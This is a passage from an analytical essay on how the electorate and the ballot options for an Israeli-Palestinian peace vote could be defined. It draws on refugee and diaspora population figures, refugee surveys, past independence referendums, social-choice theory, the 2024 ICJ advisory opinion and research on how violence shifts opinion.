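| Registered refugees outside the territory | 3.4 million | Yes, it could end their claims | Only those who move |
| Other Palestinians abroad | 4.7 million | Some of them heavily | Only those who move |
| Jews abroad | 8.5 million, or about 16 million with eligible relatives | Yes, if it changed their right to immigrate | Only those who move |
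| Future residents | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, keeps the refugee register. According to *UNRWA's ability to fulfil its mandate across its areas of operation* (2026), a briefing by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), UNRWA defines a refugee as someone who normally lived in Palestine between June 1946 and May 1948 and lost both home and livelihood in the 1948 war. The definition also covers descendants, but only through the male line. People displaced by the 1967 war can get help from UNRWA without being registered.

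There were about 6 million registered Palestinian refugees in August 2024, according to the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics' *World Refugee Day* (2026), and roughly 57 percent of them, or 3.4 million, lived in Jordan, Syria and Lebanon. The bureau's release from the year before (Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics, 2025) put 2.5 million of 5.9 million refugees in the West Bank and Gaza, which also leaves 3.4 million elsewhere. UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends* (2025) gives 2.4 million for Jordan and 486,300 for Lebanon. The Syrian figure is the least reliable because, according to the Migration Policy Institute, about a fifth of the refugees registered there may have left during the civil war.

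UNRWA's refugee register would make a poor voter list. It leaves out families who settled outside the areas where UNRWA operates and the children of refugee women who married non-refugees. Shikaki, PSR's director, is registered, but his children are not.

The Palestinian diaspora is the larger one and is harder to count. By PCBS figures, 8.1 million Palestinians live abroad, 6.8 million of them in Arab countries. Hillis (2026), in *Palestinian Demographic Indicators*, puts 4.88 million in Jordan, nearly all Jordanian citizens, but that estimate is a 2009 figure projected forward at Jordan's general growth rate. His total for the other Arab countries rises by 20 percent between 2024 and 2025, which must be mostly a revision. He estimates that 1.26 million live outside the Arab world and suspects the true number is up to 190,000 higher.

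The Israeli demographer Sergio DellaPergola, the usual source for Jewish population figures, counted about 15.7 million Jews worldwide in 2023, some 8.5 million of them outside Israel. Israel's Law of Return entitles more people to immigrate, because since 1970 it has also covered the children and grandchildren of a Jew, and their spouses. DellaPergola's estimate for 2018 implies about 16 million eligible people abroad.

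In a pooled count, the choice of which of these groups to include affects the result more than any views voters are likely to hold about the settlement. The table gives total population, in millions, because the age breakdown of the diasporas is too uncertain to estimate the number of adults.

| Electorate | Jews and "others" | Palestinians | Larger side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents only | 7.8 | 7.4 | Jews, 51% |
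| Residents and registered refugees | 7.8 | 10.8 | Palestinians, 58% |
| Residents and all Palestinians abroad | 7.8 | 15.5 | Palestinians, 67% |
| Residents and Jews abroad | 16.3 | 7.4 | Jews, 69% |
| Residents and both diasporas | 16.3 | 15.5 | Jews, 51% |
| Residents, Palestinians abroad and all whom the Law of Return covers | about 24 | 15.5 | Jews, 61% |

Under a double majority, the relative size of the two peoples does not affect the result, but counting refugees and diasporas changes the makeup of each electorate. If registered refugees abroad voted alongside residents of the West Bank and Gaza, they would make up about 38 percent of the Palestinian electorate. An agreement approved by 55 percent of residents would then also need the approval of about 42 percent of those refugees to pass. If all Palestinians abroad could vote, residents would be a minority of the electorate.

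### Should refugees have a vote?

Suppose two brothers left Jaffa in 1948, one for Gaza and the other for Beirut. If only residents can vote on a settlement, the grandchildren in Gaza can vote but those in Beirut can't, though both families lost the same house. The electorate would then depend on the war of 1948 and the border policy that followed it. Under the same rule, a government could drive people out and then hold a fair vote among those who remained.

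The terms of a typical agreement strengthen the case for counting people outside the territory. The peace package in the joint polls includes an end to all claims, and those claims belong largely to people who live elsewhere. Whatever the claims' legal standing, a Palestinian who has never left Hebron has no obvious authority to give up another family's claim to a house in Haifa.

One argument against counting refugees abroad is that they would not live with most of what they voted on. A family in Amman could help reject an agreement and carry on as before, while a family in Gaza would still be living in a tent. Residents would also bear the risks if a border moved or an army withdrew. Nearly everyone who remembers the homes in question is now over 80, and many refugees in Jordan are citizens and can vote there.

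Opponents also say that counting refugees would decide the outcome in advance. In a pooled vote between two options that sharply divide the two peoples, it probably would, and no Israeli government would agree to hold such a vote. But leaving refugees out also biases the result, though less visibly, because everyone is used to counting residents.

This objection is much weaker under a double majority, where refugees' votes can't outweigh Israeli ones. Palestinians would still disagree about how much say those abroad should have over the lives of those at home. One compromise, following Goodin's idea of limiting what voters decide, would have residents vote on borders and security, and refugees everywhere vote on the refugee terms. That fits the interests of both groups well. The practical drawback is that negotiators trade one set of terms for another, and a no on either ballot would undo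 the trade.

Having a representative negotiate for refugees is less demanding than holding a ballot. PSR (2003) asked refugees who should negotiate for them. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) was the choice of 86 percent in Lebanon and 73 percent in the West Bank and Gaza, but only 40 percent in Jordan, where 28 percent preferred the Jordanian government. Refugees in Lebanon might have accepted the PLO's signature in place of a ballot, but no one has asked them that question in more than twenty years.

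### Jews abroad, and whether one principle fits both

The claim of Jews abroad to be counted rests mainly on safety. Jews who fled Europe in the 1930s found most countries closed to them, and the Law of Return exists to prevent that from happening again. A Jew in Paris who never plans to move would still lose a possible refuge if a new state repealed the law. An equal single state might well repeal it, but a two-state agreement almost certainly would not, so the strength of the claim depends on which options are on the ballot.

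The case against counting the Jewish diaspora is simpler than the case against counting refugees. Most Jews abroad have never lived in the territory, and they can get a vote by moving there, since Israel grants them citizenship on arrival. Israel itself doesn't poll them, and it lets only diplomats and a few other categories of citizens vote from abroad.

The affected principle can't easily include refugees and exclude Jews abroad, because a settlement could affect both. The subjected principle ordinarily excludes both, but Abizadeh's version favours refugees because Israel's border keeps them out. Ancestry doesn't separate the two groups. If descent from former inhabitants is enough to be counted, Jews can point to ancestors in ancient Judea, and any cut-off date between antiquity and 1948 would look chosen to produce a particular result.

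One principle that separates Palestinian refugees from Jews abroad is that nobody should lose a vote because someone else keeps them out. It would cover people who have a family home in the territory but are barred from living there. Most Palestinian refugees meet that test, and almost no Jews abroad do, because they are allowed to move there. The test also treats the two peoples alike. If a future Palestinian-ruled state expelled Jews and barred their return, those Jews would keep their votes.

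A serious Israeli reply is that every state controls immigration and that descendants of refugees elsewhere don't usually keep a vote in the country their grandparents left. The principle also needs a limit on how many generations it covers, or the electorate will keep growing. A limit of two or three generations after displacement would include most of today's refugees but not their descendants indefinitely. This limit is a compromise that doesn't follow from either philosophical principle.

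### Future residents

Today's children and people not yet born will live under a settlement longer than anyone who votes on it. Both principles support counting them, but they can't vote. Parents could cast a ballot for each child under 18, as the demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986. By the earlier rough estimates of the adult population, this would lower the Jewish share of a residents' vote from 54 to 51 percent, because Palestinians have more children.

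No such device works for people who don't exist yet, because the settlement helps to determine who they will be. An agreement that admits refugees would lead to a different future population from one that encourages Jewish immigration, so counting either population in advance would assume the settlement that the count is supposed to help choose. Terms that later voters can revise would probably serve future residents better. Northern Ireland's settlement, for instance, allows repeated referendums on joining the Republic of Ireland, at least seven years apart.

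### What refugees chose in 2003

Between January and June 2003, PSR surveyed 4,506 refugee families, about 1,500 each in Jordan, Lebanon, and the West Bank and Gaza. Shikaki described the work in the Brookings Institution's *Palestinian Refugees* (2003), the transcript of a talk he gave that July. All the interviewers were refugees. In the first trial, 60 percent of people refused to take part, but after nearly a year of rewording and training, the refusal rate fell to about 1 percent. PSR left out Syria because it would not have controlled the fieldwork there.

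The interviewers read out a proposal that drew on the Israeli–Palestinian talks at Taba, Egypt, in January 2001. Palestinians would have a state, and Israel would recognize the right of return, but the two sides would agree that only "a small number of refugees" would return to Israel, over several years. Each family then chose where it would live. These were the first choices, in percent.

| Option | West Bank and Gaza | Jordan | Lebanon | All three |
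| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel, under an annual quota | 12 | 5 | 23 | 10 |
| The Palestinian state, with compensation | 38 | 27 | 19 | 31 |
| Land that Israel would transfer to the Palestinian state in a swap, with compensation | 37 | 10 | 21 | 23 |
| The present host country, with compensation | – | 33 | 11 | 17 |
| A Western country, with compensation | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| None of these | 9 | 16 | 17 | 13 |
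| No opinion | 2 | 8 | 0 | 5 |

PSR calculated that about 374,000 people would want to move to Israel, and that about 784,000 would want to move from Jordan and Lebanon to the Palestinian state. Most of those who chose Israel did not want to be Israelis, and fewer than a third of them would still go if Israeli citizenship were compulsory.

Dozens of refugees protested the findings before Shikaki could present them, pelting him with eggs and smashing his office windows, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Poll on Right of Return to Israel Provokes Furor*. The article also described most refugees as ready to abandon their claims, but PSR did not find this. Under the proposal, Israel would first recognize the right of return, and PSR cited earlier surveys in which more than 95 percent called that right sacred.

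Critics with opposite politics attacked the same wording. In The Electronic Intifada's *Who said Palestinians gave up the right of return?*, Abunimah pointed out that the options offered compensation to everyone except those who went to Israel. An analysis on the Washington Institute website agreed and added that "fair compensation" let people imagine very large sums. Of the West Bank and Gaza refugees who chose an option with compensation, about two thirds thought $100,000 to $500,000 per family would be fair. In *What Do Palestinian Refugees Really Want?*, BADIL, a Palestinian refugee-rights organisation, objected most to the limit on returns. At Taba, the Israeli paper had capped total returns and the Palestinian paper had not, and the survey followed the Israeli one. BADIL also noted that families tend to decide together, so one household's choice could change if its relatives chose differently.

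The critics are right that the 10 percent figure can't predict how many people would go if Israel set no limit and paid returnees too. The limit and the lack of payment for returnees both lowered the figure. The Washington Institute article reports that Shikaki conceded he had asked no direct question about that scenario. But the critics' own guesses rest on less evidence than the survey does. Abunimah also observed that even 10 percent came to almost 400,000 people, several times the 100,000 in today's peace package.

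PSR interviewed heads of household, who were mostly older. This weakness in the sample matters more for a vote, because younger adult refugees would also be in the electorate and may have wanted something quite different. Only 1 percent of those interviewed in the West Bank and Gaza wanted to emigrate to the West, whereas Shikaki's other surveys had found 20 to 40 percent of refugees there willing to leave for good, depending on age.

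Where refugees want to live also doesn't show how they would vote, but two other results from the survey give a better indication. Refugees in the West Bank and Gaza split evenly on the Taba proposal, as did those in Lebanon, while in Jordan 50 percent accepted it and 37 percent rejected it. Adding refugees abroad to the electorate would therefore have changed little. PSR then described an agreement that settled everything except the refugee question. In the West Bank and Gaza 53 percent of refugees supported it, but in Jordan only 36 percent did, and opposition in Lebanon was stronger still. A majority was willing to wait for an answer to the refugee question only where refugees would gain a state in the meantime. A vote limited to residents of the West Bank and Gaza could therefore approve an agreement at the expense of refugees abroad.

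Later surveys mostly cover Palestinians inside the territory.

In an August 2010 poll in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Palestinian Public Opinion Polls*, 87.5 percent of respondents called the right of return and compensation essential to a peace agreement. In a Washington Institute poll, only 5 percent of West Bankers said they would probably move to Israel if they could. As in 2003, far more people insist on the right than plan to use it. Neither poll covers refugees in Lebanon, Syria or Jordan, whose wishes are most in doubt.

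### How four referendums drew the line

Organisers of votes on independence have faced the same choice, and they have usually let exiles vote.

| Vote | Who could vote | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eritrea, 1993 | Eritreans by descent from either parent, at home or abroad | 99.8% for independence |
| East Timor, 1999 | People born there, their children, and the spouses of both | 78.5% against staying in Indonesia with autonomy |
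| South Sudan, 2011 | Members of southern communities by descent, and people whose families had lived there since 1956 | 98.8% for independence |
| Western Sahara, planned for 1992 | People on the 1974 Spanish census, later widened to others with family or residence ties | No vote |

Eritreans cast roughly a quarter of their ballots abroad, in Sudan, Ethiopia and many other countries. About 13,000 of the roughly 450,000 East Timorese voters registered outside the territory, and about 60,000 of the 3.9 million southern Sudanese voters registered outside Sudan. The rules also kept out many newcomers. Indonesians who had moved to East Timor after the 1975 invasion could vote only if they had married into a local family or had a parent born there. A similar rule in the West Bank would exclude a settler born in Tel Aviv but admit her daughter born in the settlement of Ariel.

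These precedents support including refugees, and their rules on descent were broader than UNRWA's. They are less helpful for close votes. All three territories would still have chosen independence if every ballot from abroad had been cast against it, so nobody had much to gain by disputing who was on the voter list.

In Western Sahara, the voter list could have decided the result. UN officials interviewed about 198,000 applicants and by early 2000 had accepted about 86,000. More than 130,000 appeals followed, many from people Morocco had put forward, and the UN gave up on the process. Sudan had a similar failure in Abyei, a border district that was due to vote on joining the south. The two governments couldn't agree whether Misseriya nomads, who graze their cattle there for part of each year, counted as residents, and the official referendum never took place.

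A vote that pooled Israelis and Palestinians would resemble Western Sahara and Abyei more than Eritrea. The three successful referendums also polled only the population that might leave. Ethiopians, Indonesians and northern Sudanese had no vote, although their governments had agreed to hold the referendums or accept the results. The closest equivalent to those referendums would be a vote among Palestinians, including refugees, on whether to accept a state that Israel had already agreed to recognize.

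## Excluding some options and some preferences before counting

Even if Israelis and Palestinians agreed on who could vote, they would have to agree on which options voters could choose. About two fifths of Israeli Jews support a state in which Palestinians lack equal rights, and a similar share of Palestinians support a state in which Jews lack equal rights. On one influential view, no level of support could justify such a state, because nobody may vote away another person's basic rights. Many constitutions apply this principle by letting courts strike down laws that most voters support.

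There are two ways to build the principle into a count. Before anyone votes, an option filter removes proposed peace settlements that violate rights or law. A preference filter keeps every proposal but ignores some of the reasons people have for wanting one, such as a wish to see the other side suffer.

### Hostile preferences and external preferences

Harsanyi's theorem adds up everyone's utilities, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded antisocial preferences from the sum, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians help people out of goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping that person to hurt another. An Israeli or Palestinian who hates the other side would still have their preferences about their own safety, home and income counted in full.

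The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin excluded much more in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* explains, he separated people's personal preferences, about what they themselves do or get, from their external preferences, about what others do or get. He wanted to ignore external preferences, kind or hostile, to avoid double counting. Suppose Huda and Amal need the last flat in a rebuilt block in Gaza equally badly. If three neighbours want Huda to have it because they like her family, Amal loses by 4 to 1 only because fewer people care about her.

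The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that this isn't double counting, since each neighbour has one vote and chooses to use it for Huda. Hart was right that no one is counted twice, but Dworkin's underlying worry still holds, because a person's share of housing or rights shouldn't depend on how popular they are.

For Israelis and Palestinians, it matters a great deal whether a filter removes only hostile preferences or all external ones. An Israeli may want Jews in France to keep their right to immigrate, and a Palestinian in Hebron may want refugees in Lebanon to return. Harsanyi would count both wishes, while Dworkin would ignore them. National feeling is largely concern for other members of the nation, so Dworkin's filter would discard much of what the two peoples are arguing about.

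### How each filter changes a tally

In this invented example, three people score three settlements. The first number in each cell is how good the settlement would be for the person's own life. The second is the extra satisfaction they would get from seeing the other national group kept down or away.

| | Annexation without equal rights | Two states | Equal single state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
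| Rivka | 6 + 4 | 5 + 2 | 5 + 0 |
| Yoni | 6 + 4 | 4 + 2 | 5 + 0 |
| Khaled | 0 + 0 | 4 + 1 | 6 + 0 |
| Total, no filter | **20** | 18 | 16 |
| Total, option filter | removed | **18** | 16 |
| Total, preference filter | 12 | 13 | **16** |

Annexation wins if every option and every preference counts. The option filter removes annexation, and two states wins, but only because all three people like the idea of keeping the others away. The preference filter excludes that satisfaction, and the equal single state wins. The example would work the same way with two Palestinians, one Israeli and an unequal state ruled by Palestinians.

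The preference filter does not reliably protect rights, because people can take away other people's rights for gain, without any malice. If annexation also gave Rivka and Yoni cheap land worth three more points each, it would score 18 counting only preferences about their own lives, and it would win again. The option filter is better for protecting rights.

The preference filter also needs information that polls don't provide. Yoni's two points for living apart might come from contempt, which the filter should ignore, or from fear of attack, which concerns his own life and should count. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Chang (2000) has a separate category for personal preferences based on external ones, such as wanting to live on a street without Arabs or without Jews. Hostility is widespread. In a 2026 survey reported by Wattan News Agency, Palestinians rated the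 other side's humanity at an average of 13 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Israeli Jews rated it at 18. But these ratings don't show how much of the support for an unequal state comes from hostility. Dworkin thought that no political system could separate personal from external preferences in practice. His remedy was rights, which keep certain decisions out of the political process when external preferences would probably determine the result.

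An option filter is simple to apply, but it affects some groups more than others. When the Geneva Initiative asked Israelis for their preferred solution in July 2026, 24.8 percent chose a single state in which Palestinians have fewer rights, and 28.6 percent chose two states. The filter would remove the first choice of about a quarter of Israelis. Most of them are probably coalition voters, since Tel Aviv University found that, among Jews with an opinion, 57 percent of coalition voters and 19 percent of opposition voters supported annexation.

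In the JMCC survey that i24NEWS reported, 47.9 percent of Palestinians favored two states, 21.7 percent a binational state and 18.6 percent one Palestinian state over the whole land. The last option doesn't necessarily deny Jews equal rights. But even if a filter removed it and all its supporters switched to a binational state, two states would still lead by 47.9 to 40.3 percent. The 2024 *Pulse* points to a similar imbalance, since far more Israeli Jews than Palestinians supported an unequal state but neither democratic alternative.

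### Sen's liberal paradox

Rights can also conflict with an outcome that everyone prefers. Ruth runs a school in Haifa and Nabil runs one in Nablus. Each has the right to decide whether their own pupils learn how the other people remember 1948. Each would rather not teach this, but cares more that the other school teaches it. They rank the outcomes as follows.

| Which school teaches the other side's account | Ruth's ranking | Nabil's ranking |
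| --- | --- | --- |
| Only Nabil's | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Only Ruth's | 4 | 1 |

Suppose both schools teach the lesson. Nabil would rather drop it, and he has the final say over his school, so "only Ruth's" ranks above "both". Ruth would then drop it too, which puts "neither" above "only Ruth's". But Ruth and Nabil both prefer "both" to "neither", so a rule that respects unanimity has to rank "both" above "neither", which makes the ranking circular.

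Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that the problem is general. No rule that works for every possible combination of preferences can give even two people the final say over one choice each, always follow unanimous preferences, and still avoid such circles. Anyone who wants to respect both rights and unanimous preferences therefore has to decide which gives way when they conflict.

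Sen thought that we should sometimes override a unanimous preference, because people may agree on an outcome for reasons that deserve no weight. Dworkin's filter does this by counting only Ruth's and Nabil's preferences about their own schools. On those preferences, both would rather drop the lesson, so the circle disappears, but they also lose an exchange that both wanted.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could instead waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. Ruth and Nabil could each promise to teach the lesson if the other did. This would be better for them, provided each can check that the other keeps the promise. Real negotiators could make such exchanges too. One example is the mutual promise to fight incitement in the joint polls, which won over many Israeli Jews. A filter that excluded every preference about the other side would discard that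 promise.

However, people can waive only their own rights. Ruth can bargain with her own curriculum, but a majority that votes for an unequal state gives up other people's rights.

### What the International Court of Justice found

An option filter needs a list of rights, and international law is the obvious source. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, about the legal consequences of Israel's occupation. The court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024) sets out its answer. An advisory opinion isn't itself binding, but it interprets binding rules.

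The court reasoned that an occupation must be temporary and cannot give the occupier sovereignty, and that states may not acquire territory by force, even for security. It found that Israel had designed its settlements, its separation wall and the extension of Israeli law to last indefinitely, and that these policies amounted to annexing large parts of the territory. It also found that Israel had denied Palestinians self-determination for decades. By 11 votes to 4, the judges concluded that these two violations made Israel's presence in the West Bank, East Jerusalem and Gaza unlawful and that Israel must end it "as rapidly as possible". By 14 to 1, they found that Israel must stop new settlement activity, evacuate all settlers and make reparation. They did not assess Israel's conduct in Gaza in response to the Hamas attack of October 2023.

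The court also found that Israel had breached the treaty article on racial segregation and apartheid. The Israel Democracy Institute points out that judges in the majority disagreed about whether this amounted to a finding of apartheid.

Only the vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, voted against everything except the finding of jurisdiction. She argued that the court lacked balanced information, bypassed Israel's consent and undermined a negotiating framework that both parties had accepted. Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham and Bogdan Aurescu also opposed the finding that Israel's presence was unlawful, but they agreed that Israel had broken the ban on acquiring territory by force and violated Palestinian self-determination. They argued that these violations did not make the occupation unlawful, and that a full withdrawal without guarantees could expose Israel to serious threats. So 14 of the 15 judges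 rejected annexation, though they were more divided over the duty to withdraw.

Israel rejected the whole opinion. In a statement published by Israel National News, the Foreign Ministry called it one-sided, said it ignored the October 2023 attack and the Jewish people's historical rights, and insisted that only direct negotiations could bring peace. Netanyahu replied that Jews were "not occupiers in their own land", according to Fox News. A draft government decision described by Middle East Eye also relied on the lack of any previous foreign sovereign in the territory.

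The security objection is a serious argument against a quick withdrawal. Even two judges in the majority, Georg Nolte and Sarah Cleveland, wrote that Israel need not leave every area at the same time. But security is a poor argument for annexation, because an army can guard a border without its government claiming sovereignty over the people who live there. The court's president, Nawaf Salam, warned that making withdrawal depend on successful negotiations would give Israel a veto and let it continue the violations for as long as it wished.

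The General Assembly has since backed the court several times. On 18 September 2024 it demanded that Israel withdraw within 12 months, by 124 votes to 14 with 43 abstentions. The United Nations' *Diverging on How Best to Resolve Crisis* (2024) reports that New Zealand and Singapore both voted in favour, but New Zealand called the deadline "frankly unrealistic" and Singapore warned that demands the parties had not negotiated might harden positions. The deadline passed without a withdrawal. TRT World's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution backing Palestinians' right to self-determination* reports that 164 states supported that right, including a right to an independent state. Anews' *UN General Assembly demands Israel end unlawful presence in Palestinian territory* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the Assembly again demanded an end to Israel's presence and endorsed two states based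 on the pre-1967 borders, by 151 votes to 8 with 17 abstentions.

### How far the law narrows the choice

| Settlement | Does it pass a filter based on the court's reasoning? |
| --- | --- |
| Israeli annexation of the West Bank without Palestinian consent | No, even with equal rights |
| Palestinian-ruled state in which Jews lack equal rights | The court did not consider it, but the treaties it applied ban such discrimination |
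| Continuation of the status quo | No, by 11 votes to 4 |
| Two states by agreement | Yes |
| Confederation by agreement | Yes |
| Equal single state by agreement | Yes |

The last three rows follow from the right of self-determination. In its 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, the General Assembly recognised that a people can exercise this right by forming an independent state, freely associating or integrating with another state, or freely choosing any other status. Palestinians could therefore agree to share a state, but a pooled vote could not lawfully impose one on them.

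The court wrote that a Palestinian state living beside Israel would contribute to regional stability, but this doesn't make two states a legal requirement. Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu regretted that the opinion didn't oblige both parties to resume negotiations towards a two-state solution. The court also told other states not to recognise changes to the occupied territory "except as agreed by the parties", which allows for the land swaps in the peace package, even though the same opinion requires Israel to evacuate every settler.

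The opinion settles much less about refugees. It requires Israel to let Palestinians displaced during the occupation return to their original homes, but the occupation began in 1967, so this doesn't cover the families who left in 1948. The court's summary mentions refugees as an issue for a final agreement only in its account of Sebutinde's dissent. For the 1948 families, Palestinians rely mainly on General Assembly Resolution 194 of that year, which stated that refugees willing to live in peace should be permitted to go home. Israel denies that this created a legal right. The opinion therefore doesn't settle whether the peace package's limit of 100,000 returnees is lawful.

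The filter has its largest effect on the default, because the court found the present situation unlawful. If the filter applies to the default as well as the proposals, rejecting a settlement would have to lead to something other than the present situation, such as a phased withdrawal with security guarantees. A veto would then give Israel much less power to keep what it has.

### Who designs the filter

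The main practical objection is that each people would use a filter to disqualify the other's central demand. Tel Aviv University's *The Palestinian-Israeli Pulse, September 2024* (2024) found that 89 percent of Palestinians and 87 percent of Israeli Jews saw their own side as the rightful owners of the land between the river and the sea. It also found that 66 percent of Israeli Jews thought Palestinians aimed to commit genocide in the October attack and the war that followed, and 61 percent of Palestinians thought the same of Israel. People with these beliefs can sincerely describe almost any concession as a violation of their rights.

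Suppose the filter first excludes any settlement in which a state permanently denies equal rights to people it rules. An Israeli drafter adds that no settlement may end Jewish self-determination, which excludes a single state with equal rights for all. A Palestinian drafter adds that no state may favour one ethnic group in immigration, which excludes any two-state agreement that keeps Israel's Law of Return. Together these rules leave little to vote on, so the drafters have made the decision instead of the voters.

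One way to detect a biased rule is to swap the names of the two peoples and ask whether the person who proposed it would still accept it. The ban on unequal rights passes easily. An Israeli who wants to protect Jewish self-determination would have to protect Palestinian self-determination too, and the resulting rule would exclude a single state that one people forced on the other, but not one that both chose. A Palestinian who wants to forbid ethnic preference in immigration would have to accept that a Palestinian state could not favour Palestinian refugees either, and would probably withdraw the rule. A rule can pass this test and still affect one side more than the other. The ban on unequal rights, for example, would leave more Israeli Jews than Palestinians without an option they support.

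Both sides' leaders have also accepted the ban on unequal rights on paper. Israel has ratified the main treaties on civil rights and racial discrimination, and the Palestinian leadership joined them in 2014. Israel has long denied that the civil rights treaty applies in the West Bank, but the court rejected that position.

Whoever designs a filter makes part of the decision. But someone has to list the options anyway, and including an unequal state is also a choice, because it treats one people's equality as something the other may vote on. What matters is how much the designer decides. A filter that removes only unequal states and forced annexation still lets voters choose between two states, a confederation and an equal single state, which differ on borders, armies and who governs whom. A longer filter that left only one settlement would make the vote pointless.

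Even if the filter has only a few rules, none of the settlements it leaves on the list has majority support among either Palestinians or Israeli Jews.

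## Preferences shaped by violence

The Israelis and Palestinians who gave these answers had lived through years of war. In September 2026, 70 percent of Palestinians told the joint pollsters that they had personally suffered or witnessed death or injury caused by Israeli actions, according to Wattan News Agency. The figure was 58 percent in 2024. Among Israeli Jews, 41 percent of those inside the pre-1967 lines and 50 percent of those in the settlements had such experience.

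If violence changed what Israelis and Palestinians say they want, an aggregation rule could count what they would have wanted without it. Applying that rule requires knowing which way violence moves opinion, by how much and for how long.

### Deaths and Palestinian opinion

The most detailed evidence on Palestinians comes from the second intifada, the uprising that began in September 2000. *The Struggle for Palestinian Hearts and Minds* (Jaeger, Klor and colleagues, 2008) combines 20 polls by Birzeit University with records of individual deaths kept by B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights organisation. Twelve of the polls, with a total of 13,692 respondents, asked whether people supported continuing negotiations with Israel. The paper compares each of 16 districts with itself over time, so lasting differences between violent and quiet districts could not produce the result.

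Ten additional Palestinian deaths in a district lowered support for negotiations there by about 2.4 percentage points in the following month, from an average of about 60 percent. They also lowered support for Fatah, the more moderate of the two main factions, by 1.5 points. Ten is a large number, since the average district had between two and three deaths in the four weeks before a poll. In the second month the effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and in the third it reversed. People who stopped supporting Fatah mostly moved to no faction, with no measurable shift to Hamas.

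Jaeger and colleagues (2012) also found that harm to civilians affected opinion more than attacks on the people the Israeli army had targeted.

The estimated effect of local deaths on support for negotiations fell to about zero when the researchers removed every change that all districts shared from one poll to the next. This could mean that local deaths had no effect, or that Palestinians reacted to the same news wherever they lived, which a comparison between districts can't detect. Jaeger and colleagues also found that deaths elsewhere lowered support for negotiations about as much as deaths nearby, which suggests the second explanation.

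It is also weak evidence about violence on the scale of the recent Gaza war. On average, about 149 Palestinians died in the 90 days before each of these polls. The war that began in October 2023 killed tens of thousands in two years, which is too far outside the data to extrapolate safely.

The effects of teenage experience seem to last longer. Using a different set of polls, the same researchers found that people who were 14 to 17 when the first intifada broke out in 1987 were more hard-line in 2000–2006 than their age and education would predict. Those who were that age when Israel and the PLO signed the Oslo accords were more moderate. Both differences were small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation on an index of political views. The first appeared only among men, which fits the fact that teenage boys did most of the fighting with soldiers, and the second appeared only among women.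 The people in each group had much in common besides the political event, so this is weaker evidence than the monthly comparison.

### Attacks, rockets and Israeli votes

Studies of Israelis mostly use election results. *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (Berrebi and Klor, 2008) compared Israeli localities in the national elections from 1988 to 2003, using differences in when and where attacks occurred. *Terrorism and voting* (Getmansky and Zeitzoff, 2014) studied rockets from Gaza, which reached more towns as Palestinian engineers increased their range. Sderot, beside the Gaza border, came under fire in 2001, and Beersheba, about 40 kilometres away, at the end of 2008. The engineers were not responding to how each town voted, so the growing range works almost like an experiment. *Rockets and votes* (Elster, 2019) instead measured damage, using compensation claims from 1999 to 2015.

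| Study | What the researchers compared | Gain for right-wing parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berrebi and Klor | Localities with and without an attack in the three months before an election | 1.35 points |
| Getmansky and Zeitzoff | Localities inside and outside rocket range | 2 to 6 points |
| Elster | Localities with more and fewer claims, per 1,000 additional claims | About 4 points |

All three studies found that voters moved to the right, but they disagree about why. Getmansky and Zeitzoff concluded that the threat of rockets was enough. Elster attributed the change to rockets that actually fell on a locality, and found that recent attacks and a locality's first exposure had the largest effects. The disagreement matters for anyone hoping to correct Israeli preferences for the effects of violence. If only direct hits change votes, people in towns that haven't been hit could show what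 the others would think without the attacks. If the threat is enough, there may be no unaffected towns left to compare, because rockets and missiles from Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran have together put the whole country within range.

Berrebi and Klor also found that attacks affected voting outside the places attacked. In left-leaning localities, a death in the locality raised the right-wing vote, while deaths elsewhere raised the left-wing vote. So the same attack can harden some people's views and make others keener to end the conflict.

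Jaeger and colleagues note that the effect on Israeli voters lasted more than a year, whereas the effect on Palestinians disappeared within 90 days. They suggest that each death has less political effect where many more people have died. The difference may also come from what the studies measured. One used votes and the other used answers to pollsters, and people may change their answer about negotiations more easily than the party they vote for.

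### Checkpoints and combat service

Life under occupation involves checkpoints as well as violence. Longo, Canetti and Hite-Rubin (2014), in *A checkpoint effect?*, studied the effects of an Israeli decision in 2009 to ease movement through some West Bank checkpoints. Before and after the change, they surveyed 599 people in 17 villages, some beside a checkpoint that Israel eased and others beside one that stayed as it was. They then subtracted the shift in opinion around the unchanged checkpoint from the shift around the eased one. The aim was to come as close as possible to a randomized experiment, as Good Authority's *Israeli checkpoints fuel support for violence* (2014) explains.

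Support for violence against Israel fell where movement became easier, and the researchers thought reduced humiliation was the likely reason. But the comparison covers only two checkpoints, so another local event could have affected one group of villages. It also measures support for violence, and a villager who stops supporting attacks may still reject every proposed peace settlement.

Many Israelis encounter the conflict through military service. Soldiers who choose combat units may already be more hawkish, so simply comparing combat veterans with other veterans could be misleading. *The Political Legacies of Combat* (Grossman, Manekin and Miodownik, 2015) addresses this problem by using the army's medical scores, which determine who is eligible for combat. It finds that combat service made Israelis less willing to negotiate and compromise, and more likely to vote for hawkish parties. The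 respondents had finished their service, so these effects lasted beyond it.

In the INSS survey of West Bank Palestinians, 96 percent of respondents named settler violence as a problem, and most did not choose two states. This doesn't show that settler violence turned anyone against two states, because almost nobody is left for comparison.

### Why Gazans might be readier to compromise

The 2026 joint poll found that Gazans were the most willing to compromise, the opposite of what we would expect if violence simply hardened people. Wattan doesn't give every West Bank figure, so the two marked "about" are calculated from the Gaza figure and the Palestinian total, with Gazans as 39 percent of the sample.

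| September 2026, percent | Gaza | West Bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffered or witnessed death or injury | 88 | about 58 |
| Support the peace package | 55 | about 37 |
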